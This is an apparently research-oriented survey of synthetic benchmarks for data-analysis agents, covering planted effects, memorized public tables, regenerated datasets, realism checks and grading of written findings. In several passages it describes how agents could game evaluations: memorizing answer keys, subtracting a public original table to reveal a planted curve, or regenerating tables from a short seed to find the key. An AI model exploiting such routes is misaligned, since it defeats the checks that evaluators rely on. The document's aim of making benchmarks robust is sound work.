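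An invented domain can supply that kind of information without the expectations, if the author keeps familiar facts out of it. Zhao and colleagues generated 5,000 pictures of coloured shapes, with a table of made-up categories, regions and seasons, so that nothing the model had learned in training would be relevant. They planted eight patterns, such as red shapes being more common in autumn, and DiscoPER found three. Those three included the only two patterns that didn't require looking at the pictures. One of these two was that temperature falls with elevation, which any language model has already learned in training.

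### When distrust is reasonable

All designs that keep real names and contradict real knowledge face the objection that a sensible analyst should sometimes refuse to believe the data. A mycologist who saw 77% of fungus records in spring would suspect the dates before concluding that the fungi peak then. Suppose the chance that these fungi really peak in spring is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that a faulty date column has created a spring peak is 1 in 50. Both explanations predict the same table, so seeing it leaves the odds at 20 to 1 in favour of a fault, and more rows of the same kind would not change them.

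The mycologist would also be right to say that the dates in iNatDisco-800-CF had been changed. A grader that accepts only "fungi peak in spring" would mark down this answer, even though it is the best one.

Established knowledge is sometimes wrong or doesn't apply, as with the daycare fines, and an agent that explains away every surprise will never discover anything. This is a reason to plant effects that contradict common knowledge, but the agent still needs a way to decide which surprises to believe. The case for planting them is stronger in NewtonBench, because the agent runs the experiments itself and can repeat them under other conditions, which an agent with a fixed table usually can't do.

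Authors can avoid part of the problem by asking about the table rather than the world. "In which season do most fungus records in this file fall?" has a correct answer even if the dates are wrong. The grader can accept that answer along with a note that the dates look suspicious. The grader can also distinguish an agent that doubts the dates from one that didn't look at them, since the first can still report the 77%. This approach doesn't help with causal questions, which are about what would happen outside the table.

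For those, the better solution is to randomize the direction of an effect only where either direction is believable. A loyalty card might raise a shop's daily sales by bringing customers back, or lower them if customers save their shopping for bonus days. Whichever direction is planted, an agent has no good reason to reject the result. To find such relationships, the author can ask a guess-only model for the direction many times, preferably using several models from different companies, and keep the relationships on which the guesses split about evenly. This leaves out cases where an agent has to overrule a firm belief, so a benchmark meant to test this still needs some effects that contradict such beliefs.

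## Regenerating datasets so that answers cannot be memorized

Choosing the direction of an effect by coin toss stops an agent from guessing it, but only while the answer key stays private. If the table and its key are put online, a later model may train on both and memorize the direction of each effect. The author then has to run the generator again and test agents on new data. How much this helps depends on which parts of the data are new.

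### What models remember of public tables

In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the first rows of well-known data files and asked them to continue word for word. Both models did this for all six popular tables in the study, including the Titanic passenger list and the California house values that SleuthBench also uses. For four of the six, GPT-4 could also continue from a random place in the file. Measurements contain unpredictable random variation, so a model that reproduces them exactly must have been trained on them. A failed test is weaker evidence, because the model may have memorized rows that the prompt didn't elicit.

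Memorization also raised the models' scores. When Bordt and colleagues slightly changed the digits and reformatted the tables, accuracy at predicting the outcome fell by an average of six percentage points on memorized tables, but not on newer ones. In another test, GPT-4 predicted the next day's value of the NASDAQ stock index with a typical error of 0.07% for 2020. For 2022, after its training data ended, the error was 1.30%, slightly worse than the 1.20% error from repeating the previous day's value.

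According to *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025), memorization tests of this kind miss contamination in smaller and open-source models. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) examined five papers that evaluate language models on public tables and found no contamination analysis in any of them.

*DSGym* (2026) withheld the data files from agents on three data-analysis benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 86.8% on DAEval, but by only 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 40.5% on QRData, so agents kept more than half of their accuracy on the last two. This test can't distinguish memorized answers from good guesses, since agents can produce both without the files.

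Tasks built from public sources can still have answers that models haven't memorized. The tasks in *LongDS-Bench* (2026) come from notebooks on the data-science site Kaggle, but the questions are new and require several exact numbers at once, such as a ranked list with a score for each entry. *LongDS-Bench* also tested models without the data files, and the results suggest that they were not recalling the answers. A planted effect is usually much easier to memorize because it can be stated in one sentence, such as "discounts above 10% add 3 sales a day."

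### Four things an author can regenerate

| What is new | What no longer helps the agent | What still helps |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | Remembered rows | The remembered effect |
| Parameters | Remembered sizes, thresholds and directions | Knowing which variables matter |
| Variables and causal structure | Knowing which variables matter | Knowing which kinds of pattern to look for |
| Templates | The old list of patterns | General skill at analysis |

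Suppose a model has memorized the discount rule from the table of 1,000 shops. If the author draws 1,000 new shops from the same rule, every row is different, but the average gap in sales will still be between about 2.7 and 3.3. The model can repeat the memorized answer without opening the file and be right.

Suppose the author also draws new parameters, so that discounts above 14% reduce sales by 2. Raising every discount from 8% to 12% then does not change sales, so the memorized claim is false. But the agent has still memorized that discounts affect sales and that the effect is a jump, so it only has to search one column for the cut-off.

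With a new causal structure, the same knowledge can mislead an agent. If opening hours now drive sales and discounts are only a decoy, an agent that goes straight to the discount column may find a gap there and report an effect that doesn't exist. A new template would go further by replacing the jump with a different pattern, such as an effect of the ratio of staff to floor space.

New parameters prevent memorized answers from passing only if they vary enough. If the author draws the peak of an inverted U evenly between 10 and 30 °C, a memorized answer of 24 °C will fall within SleuthBench's 5% tolerance whenever the new peak lies between about 22.9 and 25.3 °C, which happens 12% of the time. With a range of only 20 to 28 °C, it would happen 30% of the time.

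*Searching for What Matters* warns future users of OpenHypBench that resampling rows from a published causal model does not create new discovery targets, which require new mechanisms and new parameters. OpenHypBench's evaluator tests claims on the causal model, so a memorized claim that customers are six percentage points more likely to leave after 47 days without a purchase would be just as correct after resampling. The paper leaves a version with continually refreshed hidden mechanisms to future work.

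### Fresh data from SleuthBench and CausalDS

Some benchmarks, such as LiveBench, use questions about newly published material to avoid overlap with training data. Jia and colleagues can instead rerun SleuthBench's whole pipeline with a new seed to generate a new table with its own reference answer.

The source tables and the 17 templates stay the same, however. An agent that obtained the original bike-rental table could match its rows to the edited ones and subtract the old rentals from the new. The noise would cancel, leaving only the planted curve. For the inverted U described earlier, the differences would be exactly 150 at 10 °C, 200 at 20 °C and 150 at 30 °C. A new seed doesn't prevent this, because the original table is still public. The author can block internet access during the test, but a model that had memorized the table could in principle still do the subtraction.

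For each new scene in CausalDS, Leban, Saarinen and Sun generate a new graph, equations, variable names, story and rows, and derive the answers from the new causal model, so there is no original table to subtract. The set of small standard graphs and the types of question stay the same.

A model can still rely on what it knows about exams when the data are new. In the irrigation scene, Kimi K2.6 correctly worked out that the subsidy might not reveal the average effect of irrigation on erosion, but it gave the wrong answer because it reasoned that the question probably came from a course or dataset where that was the expected answer.

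### Fictional companies

Generators of company data have the same problem on a larger scale, because a question may involve many tables and systems. These benchmarks mostly test whether agents can find and combine business records, so their answer keys contain totals, lists and dates more often than planted effects.

*The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) generates a fictional company with employees, customers, sales and support tickets. Whoever creates the company chooses an industry, a size, a business model, a set of software products and a seed. Simulated versions of products such as Salesforce and Slack each rebuild the company from the same seed, so their customer records match without the products exchanging data. Each part of the generator has its own stream of random numbers, so a developer can extend the support tickets without changing the sales records.

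The company also has internal databases. A language model designs their tables once, from a list of business questions, and ordinary code then fills them for each seed. For a question about undeleted failed jobs in one region, the code plants some rows that meet all three conditions and some that meet only two. It then computes the answer from the finished tables, because other rows may match by chance. If it planted 12 matching jobs and 3 others matched by chance, the answer is 15, and an answer key based only on the planted rows would cause a correct agent to be marked wrong.

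A new seed can also spoil a question that worked before. If a question asks for the three accounts with the most tickets, the company generated from the new seed may have a tie for third place. Gruenbaum and colleagues check every generated database for ties. They also run deliberately flawed solvers, such as one that ignores a condition, and flag any question that such a solver gets right.

A new seed changes the values in an internal database but keeps its tables and questions, so a memorized total will be wrong but a memorized query will still return the right answer. This makes the benchmark a weaker test of whether an agent can work out how unfamiliar data is organized.

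*SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) can change the tables and questions too. The system, built at Google, takes a short description of a business and simulates the events that create its data. In a 14-day coffee-shop example, the shop starts recording customers' milk choices on day 3, and a policy on free staff drinks begins on day 10. An agent asked about milk choices has to notice that sales before day 3 have no milk entry.

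A hidden log records every operation in the simulation. Zhang and colleagues use it to write and check a program that computes each answer. The log also exposes ambiguous questions and faulty draft programs, which shows that automatic generation doesn't guarantee a correct answer key. Generating a new company and its tasks takes minutes to hours, but the system still draws on a fixed set of five difficulties, such as changed table structures and redundant copies of tables.

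### Public generators and leaked seeds

When a generator is public, a developer can train a model on any number of its datasets. The model won't have seen the test table, but it can learn that every OpenHypBench effect belongs to one of seven families and write a script that searches for each. Some of this is real skill, since thresholds and reversals also occur in real data, but the score no longer indicates how well the model would handle a pattern outside those families. A benchmark's author can measure this by keeping a few templates private and comparing scores on the private and public ones.

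If the generator is public and deterministic, the seed is as sensitive as the answer key, because anyone with the seed can reproduce the key. Short seeds are also easy to guess. With seeds from 0 to 9,999 and a generator that takes one second per table, an agent could generate every possible table in under three hours and look for the one it was given. A secret, randomly chosen 64-bit seed rules this out.

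Answer keys can also leak through publication. The CausalDS repository includes the private grading data for its realistic exam. This lets other researchers verify the scores, but models trained later may have seen the answers. An agent with a search tool could also find them during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes searches that turn up a benchmark's name, the source behind a question, or the answer itself. CausalDS runs its agents without network access, so they can't search for the answers during the test.

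### How much a score depends on the draw

Regenerating a dataset makes scores harder to compare, because one version may be easier than another. If one model scores 75% on last year's tasks and another scores 80% on this year's, the second model may have scored higher only because its tasks were easier.

The most direct way to measure how much a model's score varies between exams is to generate several with the same settings and run the model on each, but this multiplies the amount of testing. Bootstrapping estimates the variation from a single exam, without running any model again. For an exam of 100 tasks, it draws 100 at random, allowing repeats, so some tasks appear more than once and about 37 don't appear at all. It then recomputes every model's score on this mock exam and repeats the process thousands of times.

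Leban and colleagues did this 10,000 times for each of their two exams, keeping the number of tasks of each grading type fixed. The table shows some of the twelve models on the realistic exam, where a lower score is better.

| Model | Score | 95% interval | 95% interval for rank | Mock exams in which GPT-6 Astra did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.211 | 0.137–0.293 | 1–2 | – |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.268 | 0.193–0.353 | 2–6 | 98% |
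| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.275 | 0.197–0.368 | 2–7 | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.354 | 0.238–0.492 | 2–10 | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.662 | 0.434–0.929 | 11–12 | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra beat GLM 5.3 in 98% of the mock exams, even though their score intervals overlap widely. Both models are given the same tasks each time, so an unusually hard mock exam tends to worsen both scores and leave the order unchanged. GLM 5.3 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in only 59% of the mock exams, little better than chance. The exam can therefore identify the best and worst models, but it can't order those ranked second to seventh.

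A newly generated exam would not have exactly the same mix of grading types. When Leban and colleagues let the mix vary, the score intervals on the realistic exam became 1.3 to 1.6 times as wide, but the endpoints of the rank intervals moved by at most one place.

Bootstrapping tasks from the realistic exam can't show what would happen with tasks unlike those in it. On the hard exam, for example, which comes from the same generator with different settings, GLM 5.3 came first and GPT-6 Astra came fourth with a score of 0.733.

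Variation between runs of the same model adds to the uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.276, 0.370 and 0.415 in three runs of the same realistic exam, a wider range than the 0.086 gap between the models in second and eighth place. Two tasks that asked for a confidence interval account for the whole range.

More runs don't make up for a small number of tasks. Gruenbaum and colleagues asked nine models the same 33 questions three times each. The best model got 76.8% right, with an interval from 61.6 to 90.9%, and only three of the 36 differences between pairs of models were statistically significant. Adding more fictional companies would help less than it seems, because the question templates would be the same. No model correctly answered the question about the median time to resolve a ticket, and a model that uses a faulty method for that question would probably get it wrong for every company.

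An agent's results on effects in the same table are not independent, since one bad decision can affect many of them. *Searching for What Matters* therefore resamples its 15 tables whole rather than its 351 effects individually. If results within a table had a correlation of only 0.05, the 351 effects would carry about as much information as 165 independent ones.

The safest way to compare an old model with a new one is to run both on the same fresh draw. Running one model on both a published draw and a fresh one can also show how much it has memorized, if the two draws are equally difficult. Suppose it scores 80% on 100 published tasks and 70% on 100 fresh ones. The 10-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 400 tasks in each set, the standard error would be about 3 points, and the same difference would be strong evidence of memorization.

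## How closely planted data resemble real data

An agent cannot have memorized the answers to a freshly generated table, but most users want to know how well it will do on real records. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) argues that controlled synthetic settings simplify real observations, and builds its benchmark from real scientific datasets. This objection is hard to test as stated, because a dataset can be realistic in some respects and not others.

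### Five parts of realism

| Part | How to check it | In an edited real table | In a generated table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal distributions | Compare each column's histogram with a real one | Unchanged outside the edited columns | Realistic if the author samples real columns |
| Dependence between variables | Compare correlations, or train a model to tell real rows from generated ones | Mostly unchanged | Set by the author's equations |
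| Measurement error and missing data | Test whether errors and gaps depend on other values | Inherited, plus any planted faults | Set by the author |
| Size and shape of effects | Compare them with published estimates | Set by the author for planted effects | Set by the author |
| Mix of problem types | Count how often each problem occurs in real work | Set by the author | Set by the author |

Marginal distributions are the easiest part of real data to reproduce, but matching them does little to guarantee realistic relationships between columns. Suppose that 20% of adults in a real table are over 65, 20% are retired, and 16% are both. A generator that draws the two columns separately gets both 20% figures right, but only 4% of its adults are both over 65 and retired. The generated table is also too easy to analyze, because an agent can more readily tell whether age or retirement drives an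 outcome when the two are uncorrelated. *Searching for What Matters* keeps the marginal distributions of real columns but replaces the causal structure, so the correlations in its tables come from the new causal models.

Missing data can be unrealistic even when the number of gaps is right. *DiscoveryBench* distorts or deletes each value independently of the others. If half of a group of 100 people earn $20,000 and half earn $60,000, the average income is $40,000. If 20 random people leave their income blank, the average of the rest will still be close to $40,000, but if the 20 are all high earners, it falls to $35,000. An agent that ignores the gaps will therefore get the average roughly right only when they are random.

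One SleuthBench template moves rows from one end of the target's range into a neutral-looking category. This imitates disguised missing data, in which an undocumented, ordinary-looking code stands for a missing value.

Small causal models often omit measurement entirely. *CausaLab* (2026) tests agents on models with three to seven variables and mostly linear equations. It acknowledges that these models do not cover the range of hidden variables and measurement processes in real science.

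### What CausalDS takes from real studies

Leban and colleagues call one of their two exams "realistic" because they base its composition on 15 outside collections. These include benchmarks built from published causal studies, causal graphs extracted from papers, biochemical equations and logical rules from models of cells. They give more weight to collections that show the quantity they need more directly, then adjust the result by hand.

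| Ingredient | Where the estimate comes from | What the realistic exam uses |
|---|---|---|
| Variable types | Treatments and outcomes in the source studies | The estimate, tilted slightly towards continuous variables |
| Main graph | Study designs, matched to small standard graphs | The estimate, plus a synthetic benchmark for graphs the designs lack |
| Number of attached graphs | Causal graphs from papers | Mostly the researchers' own figures |
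| Equations | Biochemical equations and logical rules | 30% from the sources, 70% spread evenly over synthetic types |
| Question types | Questions in the source collections | 15% from the sources, 85% spread evenly over ten types |
| Effects that are not identifiable | 0.4% in the sources | A requested 10% |

The graphs and variable types follow published work fairly closely, but the equations and questions follow it much less closely. Leban and colleagues reduced the weight of the equation sources because most come from biology. In those sources, 78% of the weight for continuous variables goes to equations in which the causes multiply, saturate or reinforce one another, and only 4% goes to straight lines. These proportions may be realistic for chemical reactions in a cell, but there is no particular reason to expect them in data on farm subsidies and irrigation.

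Leban and colleagues also set most of the distribution of attachment counts themselves, because the graphs from papers implied that two attachments are at least as common as one, which they considered structurally implausible.

They use how hard information is to find in a text as a proxy for measurement noise. They record whether a source states the information needed for an answer fully in the passage, partly in the passage, elsewhere in the document, or nowhere. The harder the information is to find, the noisier the version of the scene they assign. This measures how complete the texts are, not how inaccurate real instruments or surveys are. They do not estimate effect size from the collections.

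A synthetic task can combine realistic parts in an unrealistic way, just as a table can have realistic age and retirement columns that don't fit together. No source shows graphs, question types, answer formats and noise levels together, so Leban and colleagues have to estimate parts of the task mix separately. They also choose equations independently of the graph.

Copying the sources exactly would have left 0.4% of effects not identifiable, so only one scene in 250 would have tested whether an agent abstains when it should. Published studies also underrepresent such cases, since researchers seldom publish questions they couldn't answer. A company analyst probably meets unanswerable questions far more often.

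### The asthma pattern

Jia and colleagues base some of SleuthBench's injections on individual findings from real analyses. One is that pneumonia patients with asthma, whom hospitals usually sent straight to intensive care, died less often than other pneumonia patients. A program that learned rules from the records had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying, and a model that used this rule to decide whom to send home would have endangered these patients. The pneumonia researchers therefore used a simpler model and rejected their most accurate ones, which were neural networks, because these could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

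SleuthBench reproduces this pattern by shifting the outcome in one category, but its injector adds no treatment that explains the shift. The question can therefore test whether an agent notices the odd category, but not whether it draws a dangerous conclusion from it.

A structural causal model could also plant the cause of the pattern. Suppose that under ordinary care, pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma and 15% of those with it, and that intensive care cuts anyone's risk by two thirds. If all the asthma patients and nobody else get intensive care, the death rates in the table will be 5% with asthma and 10% without. An author can then ask what the death rate among asthma patients would be if they got ordinary care. The answer is 15%, but an agent that took the raw pattern at face value would expect them to do better than everyone else.

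A documented case shows that a pattern occurs in real data, but not how often. Seventeen templates could therefore each be based on a documented case and still poorly represent the problems that analysts face.

### Planted faults and real incidents

The most direct evidence on whether results from planted faults carry over to real ones comes from *DataTrace*, in which agents trace a wrong figure in a database back to the table or query that caused it. Some tasks contain planted faults, and others come from real incidents in public code repositories. *DataTrace* includes a real incident only if the symptom appears before the developers' fix and disappears after it, so the fix shows what the cause was.

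The benchmark's creators compared the two kinds of task twice, with three models each time.

| Comparison | Model | Correct on planted faults | Correct on real incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 incidents | GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| | GPT-5 mini | 19% | 45% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 11% | 10% |
| 40 incidents | GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 97% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41% | 5% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 0% |

The ten-incident comparison used 258 runs on planted faults and 60 on real incidents (each model tried each incident twice). The planted and real faults had no types in common, so the total variation distance between the two mixes was 1.0, the maximum. Almost all the real incidents were queries that ran without an error but did not compute what the analyst had asked for. The planted faults were mostly structural, and many raised an error.

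Even so, the models ranked in the same order both times. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because three models can be ordered in only six ways and GPT-5 would rank above GPT-4o mini on almost any sensible test. The lower rankings in the 40-incident comparison are also uncertain. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved two real incidents and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved none. If the two models were equally good, DeepSeek would have both successes about a quarter of the time.

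The scores themselves did not carry over to real incidents. DeepSeek found 41% of planted faults, which might seem good enough for a cheap first check, but it missed 95% of the real incidents. GPT-5.6 Sol's 97% there may be inflated, because the incidents came from public sources and the model could have seen some of the fixes in training.

In the ten-incident comparison, models sometimes named the right cause without inspecting enough of the evidence, on both planted and real tasks. On the main set of planted faults, however, all 75 such answers involved faults that raised an explicit error, whereas most real incidents raised none. This failure may therefore have different causes in the two settings.

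This result concerns faults in data pipelines, so it is only indirect evidence about planted statistical effects. An agent that finds a badly written join doesn't have to separate an effect from noise, adjust for a confounder or decide whether 1,000 rows are enough.

### The two halves of DiscoveryBench

DiscoveryBench is more relevant, since both its real and its synthetic tasks involve finding relationships in data. Its 2024 paper describes the models' performance on the two sets of tasks as similar and presents this as a sign that the synthetic tasks capture the complexity of real work. The averages below, on a scale from 0 to 100, cover three agent designs and exclude a fourth that received the grader's score after each attempt.

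| Model | Real tasks | Synthetic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4 (preview version) | 15.3 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.4 | 11.5 |

Low scores on both the real and the synthetic tasks don't show that the two are alike, since they could be hard for different reasons. The order of the models is more informative. Llama 3 came last on the real tasks and first on the synthetic ones. Across the nine combinations of model and agent design, the rank correlation between real and synthetic scores is about −0.2, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With only nine combinations and gaps of a few points, chance could hide a moderate positive correlation, but these scores provide no evidence that the synthetic tasks rank agents as the real ones do.

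The real half is an imperfect standard for comparison. Llama 3 scored 11.5 on it without seeing the data, about the same as with it. If those points came from memory of published studies or from good guesses, a perfect synthetic test of data analysis should not reproduce the model's score on the real half. The models tested are long out of date, but repeating the comparison with current agents would be more informative than the original claim of similarity.

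### Is a planted answer the truth?

A more basic criticism is that every ground truth, in real and synthetic benchmarks alike, is a human construction. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue this in *Position*, because people decide what to measure, which categories to use and whose judgement counts. In one of their examples, a model classified the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When its developers merged the types into five and trained a new model, accuracy rose to 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on what the map is for. Högberg and colleagues also note that researchers sometimes call synthetic data a "perfect" or "known" truth because they control the data.

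This criticism also applies to the planted part of an answer key, even though the author knows exactly what the generator did. The author still decided which effects to plant, which definition of "strongest" to use and how close an estimate must be. SleuthBench accepts a peak within 5% of the reference. Someone who thinks 10% is close enough would give the same agents different scores, even while agreeing about the data.

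Högberg and colleagues recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results. This takes a lot of work when experts have to relabel everything, but little with a generator. An author can regrade the same reports with tolerances of 2%, 5% and 10%, or generate one exam with the CausalDS mix of equations and another with only the biological ones. If the agents' ranking stays the same, it doesn't depend much on that choice.

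Defenders of synthetic benchmarks can reply that the data were never meant to resemble real data in every respect. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) states that a synthetic benchmark need not reproduce the absolute accuracy measured on real data, but must at least rank models in the same order. A benchmark for data-analysis agents should arguably also reproduce the types of failure seen on real data, because developers use benchmarks to decide what to fix.

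Results from other fields are mixed on whether synthetic data rank methods in the same order as real data, and the answer depends on the benchmark. *SPBench* (2026) compared methods for cleaning up seismic recordings on synthetic and field data. For removing random noise, about 87% of the pairs of methods came out in the same order on both, where chance would give 50%. The figure was about 75% for filling in missing traces, where the top three methods changed completely, and 69% for suppressing waves that travel along the ground. *GraphUniverse* (2025) reports that its own generator of network data ranked models much as real data did, while rankings from an older generator had weak and sometimes negative correlations with those from real data.

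Synthetic data can also rank models in the same order as real data but produce different errors. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) tested four models on detecting road debris in real and synthetic drone images. The ranking was the same on both, although only three of the six pairwise differences were statistically clear on both. But all four models raised more false alarms on the synthetic images, so a developer who relied on those images would have worked on the wrong problem.

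How well synthetic data substitute for real data also depends on what the benchmark compares. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) studied systems that look up documents before answering. Synthetic questions ranked the settings of the search step much as human-written ones did, but they did not rank the language models consistently. GPT-4o wrote the synthetic questions, and the paper suggests that their style may have favoured GPT-4o. A similar bias could arise in any benchmark where a language model proposes the effects to plant.

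### What a decisive study would measure

A decisive study would need real tables with trustworthy answers. These are scarce, which is why researchers plant effects in synthetic data, but some exist. When researchers have both a randomized experiment and ordinary records of the same treatment, they can use the experiment's result to check answers drawn from the records. The study would pair each real table with a planted one of similar size and use the same wording, tools and grading rules for both.

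A study comparing how agents rank on planted and real data would need many agents, including some of similar ability. With 12 agents, an observed rank correlation of 0.8 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. Even a high correlation can mislead, because a generally stronger model tends to do better on everything. *SYNCR* (2026), a synthetic benchmark on understanding several videos at once, ranked 17 models much as two sets of real tasks did, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.92. Adjusting for model size lowered these only to 0.78 and 0.87, but the paper still warns that general skill with video could explain them. A study of data-analysis agents could check for this by testing whether scores on planted effects predict performance on real data better than scores on an unrelated test, such as a coding exam, do.

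Correlations are also a poor measure of how much a wrong choice matters. *Synthics* (2026), which generates data resembling physics problems, measures regret, the accuracy lost on real tasks by choosing the configuration that did best on synthetic ones. As a control, it also ranks configurations on pure noise, and that ranking was essentially unrelated to the one on real tasks. For data-analysis agents, regret would be the number of real findings a user misses, or false ones they accept, by choosing the agent that did best on planted data.

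The study should record how each agent fails as well as how often. An agent may miss an effect, identify the right variable but get the shape of its effect wrong, mistake a decoy for a cause, or answer when it should abstain. If an agent's errors come from decoys in planted tables but from missing data in real ones, similar total scores on the two would be a coincidence.

Finally, the study should vary one part of realism at a time, for example by releasing the same planted effects with columns correlated as in real data and with independent columns, or with random and with selective gaps. This would show which parts affect the ranking. Differences in the mix of problems are easier to handle, because the author can reweight the planted tasks to match real frequencies. But reweighting works only for problems that appear in both the planted and the real data, and none did in DataTrace's ten-incident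 comparison.

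## Matching written findings to the planted effects

A grader has to decide whether an agent's sentence describes the same effect as an entry in the answer key. Take the 1,000 shops again, half of them large, with discounts assigned at random. This time the generator uses the rule

sales = 50 + 3 × (large shop with a discount above 10%) + noise

The answer key has one entry: "In large shops, discounts above 10% add 3 sales a day." Suppose that five agents send in these reports:

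| Name | Report |
|---|---|
| Accurate | Large shops sell about 3.2 more items a day when they discount by more than 10%. |
| All-shops | Discounts above 10% add about 1.5 sales a day. |
| Small-shops | In small shops, discounts above 10% add 3 sales a day. |
| No-direction | In large shops, discounts affect sales. |
| Catch-all | Pricing and shop characteristics influence performance. |

Only the small-shops report is false. The all-shops report is right on average, because discounts add 3 sales in half the shops and nothing in the other half. The no-direction and catch-all reports are also true, but a shopkeeper would learn little from them. A grader that checked only for truth would pass four reports, although just one describes the planted effect in full.

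### Fixed answers

SleuthBench avoids most of this difficulty by asking for a short answer in a set format, such as a column name, a pair of columns, a category or a column with a value. Jia and colleagues grade each answer as correct, partial or incorrect. For a column with a value, a correct answer needs the right column and a value within 5% of the reference. An answer is partial if it gives the right column with a value outside that range, or only one column of a pair. A lone number outside the range and an empty answer are both incorrect. An unrequested explanation doesn't affect the grade unless it contradicts the answer.

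Ordinary code checks the clear numerical answers, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, grades the rest. Only fully correct answers count towards accuracy. Of the 840 answers from agents that had only the Python tool, 55 were partially correct. Giving those half credit would raise overall accuracy by about three percentage points and leave the six models in the same order. Jia and colleagues report no comparison between GPT-4o mini and human graders, but most answers are a single name or label, which leaves little room for grading errors.

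The width of a percentage tolerance depends on the units. If rentals peak at 24 °C, a 5% tolerance allows an error of 1.2 °C. The same peak in Fahrenheit is 75.2 °F, and 5% of that is 3.8 °F, or 2.1 °C. For a peak at 0 °C, the tolerance would allow no error. A tolerance based on the column's spread would avoid this.

Fixed formats also discard information. If agents only have to name the column that makes sales jump and the value at which it does, the accurate, all-shops and small-shops reports all become "discount, 10" and pass. The author could also ask for the type of shop, but that would reveal to the agents that the effect depends on it.

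### Splitting a finding into parts

*DiscoveryBench* lets the agent answer in a sentence. Its judge, originally a preview version of GPT-4, compares the sentence with the stored hypothesis in four steps:

1. The judge splits both hypotheses into smaller claims and notes each claim's context (the part of the data it applies to), variables and relationship.
2. It pairs claims whose contexts mean the same. An F1 score measures how well the two sets of contexts agree.
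3. For each pair, a second F1 score measures how well the variables agree.
4. The judge compares the relationships. An exact match gets 1, a broader relationship that includes the true one gets 0.5, and anything else gets 0.

The hypothesis matching score is then

score = 100 × F1(contexts) × average of [F1(variables) × relationship]

where the average covers the paired claims. The accurate report scores 100. The no-direction report has the right context and variables but a broader relationship, so it scores 50. The other three get 0 because their contexts don't match. The all-shops report, which has the right threshold and a correct average, therefore does worse than "in large shops, discounts affect sales."

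The score depends on how the judge splits the hypotheses. If the answer key also mentioned that discounts have no effect in small shops, the judge could treat this as a separate claim. The accurate report would then cover one context out of two, for a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, and its score would fall from 100 to 67. The scoring also has no rule for effect sizes, so if an agent claimed 6 extra sales instead of 3, the judge would have to decide whether that is still the same relationship.

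The 2024 paper doesn't report how often the judge agrees with people. Researchers still use the score, though not always with the same judge. *Agentics 2.0* (Gliozzo, Lee and Defosse, 2026) applied it to 186 of the real tasks with GPT-4o as the judge. Because the judge makes every decision in the four steps, a change of judge could account for part of any difference between an old score and a new one.

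### Structured claims

OpenHypBench requires a claim's variables, direction and effect size, plus a condition if there is one. *Searching for What Matters* describes how its evaluator processes the claims:

1. Code reads the fields. Claude Opus 4.8 tries again if that fails, and a claim that still can't be read counts as false.
2. The evaluator removes duplicates. Two claims are duplicates if they have the same variables, the same form and equivalent conditions, even if they differ in direction or size.
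3. It tests each remaining claim by intervention, using 60,000 pairs of simulated cases. The claimed size must be within 10% of the true one.
4. For each claim that passes, code draws up a shortlist of similar planted effects, and Claude Opus 4.8 decides whether the claim is equivalent to one of them.

OpenHypBench uses only yes/no outcomes, but the same rules could apply to the shops. An effect size between 2.7 and 3.3 would be close enough, so the accurate report, which gives 3.2, would pass.

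| Report | Column and threshold only | *DiscoveryBench* score | OpenHypBench rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Correct | 100 | True and matched |
| All-shops | Correct | 0 | True but not matched |
| Small-shops | Correct | 0 | False |
| No-direction | Partial | 50 | Incomplete, so counted as false |
| Catch-all | Incorrect | 0 | Incomplete, so counted as false |

The all-shops report and the small-shops report get different grades under OpenHypBench's rules but the same grade under each of the other two methods. The all-shops report raises the agent's precision but not its recall.

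This design also leaves the judge less to decide. The intervention removes false claims before the judge does any matching, so a false claim can't be matched to a planted effect because it sounds similar. The judge can still confuse two true claims, and the paper describes no human check of the judge's decisions.

The size rule strongly affects the results. HypAgent missed 172 of the 351 planted effects, and the paper attributes 32 of these misses to a wrong effect size. Without the size rule, its recall could have been as high as 0.60 instead of 0.51. A user who only wants to know which customers are likely to leave might prefer recall measured without the rule.

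### Scoring by similarity

InsightBench gives agents the most freedom. They receive a table and a broad goal and return a list of insights in their own words. Sahu and colleagues have Llama 3 70B score how closely each of these resembles each planted insight. The agent's score for a dataset is

score = average over planted insights of (highest similarity to any of the agent's insights)

A separate score compares the agent's summary with the one in the answer key.

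Sahu and colleagues also report ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, though they note that such measures agree poorly with human preferences. For example, the small-shops report is wrong but has a ROUGE-1 of 0.91 because it differs from the answer key by only one word, while the accurate report gets 0.37 because it is worded differently.

To check their judge, Sahu and colleagues compared it with G-Eval, a similar method that uses a GPT model. The two gave similar scores and showed the same trend across agents. But two language models can make the same mistakes, so this is weak evidence that either agrees with people. To save time, they also tried having the judge match all the insights in one step, but it often chose the wrong match when a better one was on the list.

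Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *InsightEval*, found faults in the answer key that distort the score. One question compares departments, but the table has no department column, so no agent can answer it properly. One insight is that there is too little data on cost-reduction goals, although the table includes that category, so an agent that wrongly gives up on those goals gets credit. The finding that most hardware incidents involve printers appears in two insights about the same dataset, so an agent that notices it gets credit twice.

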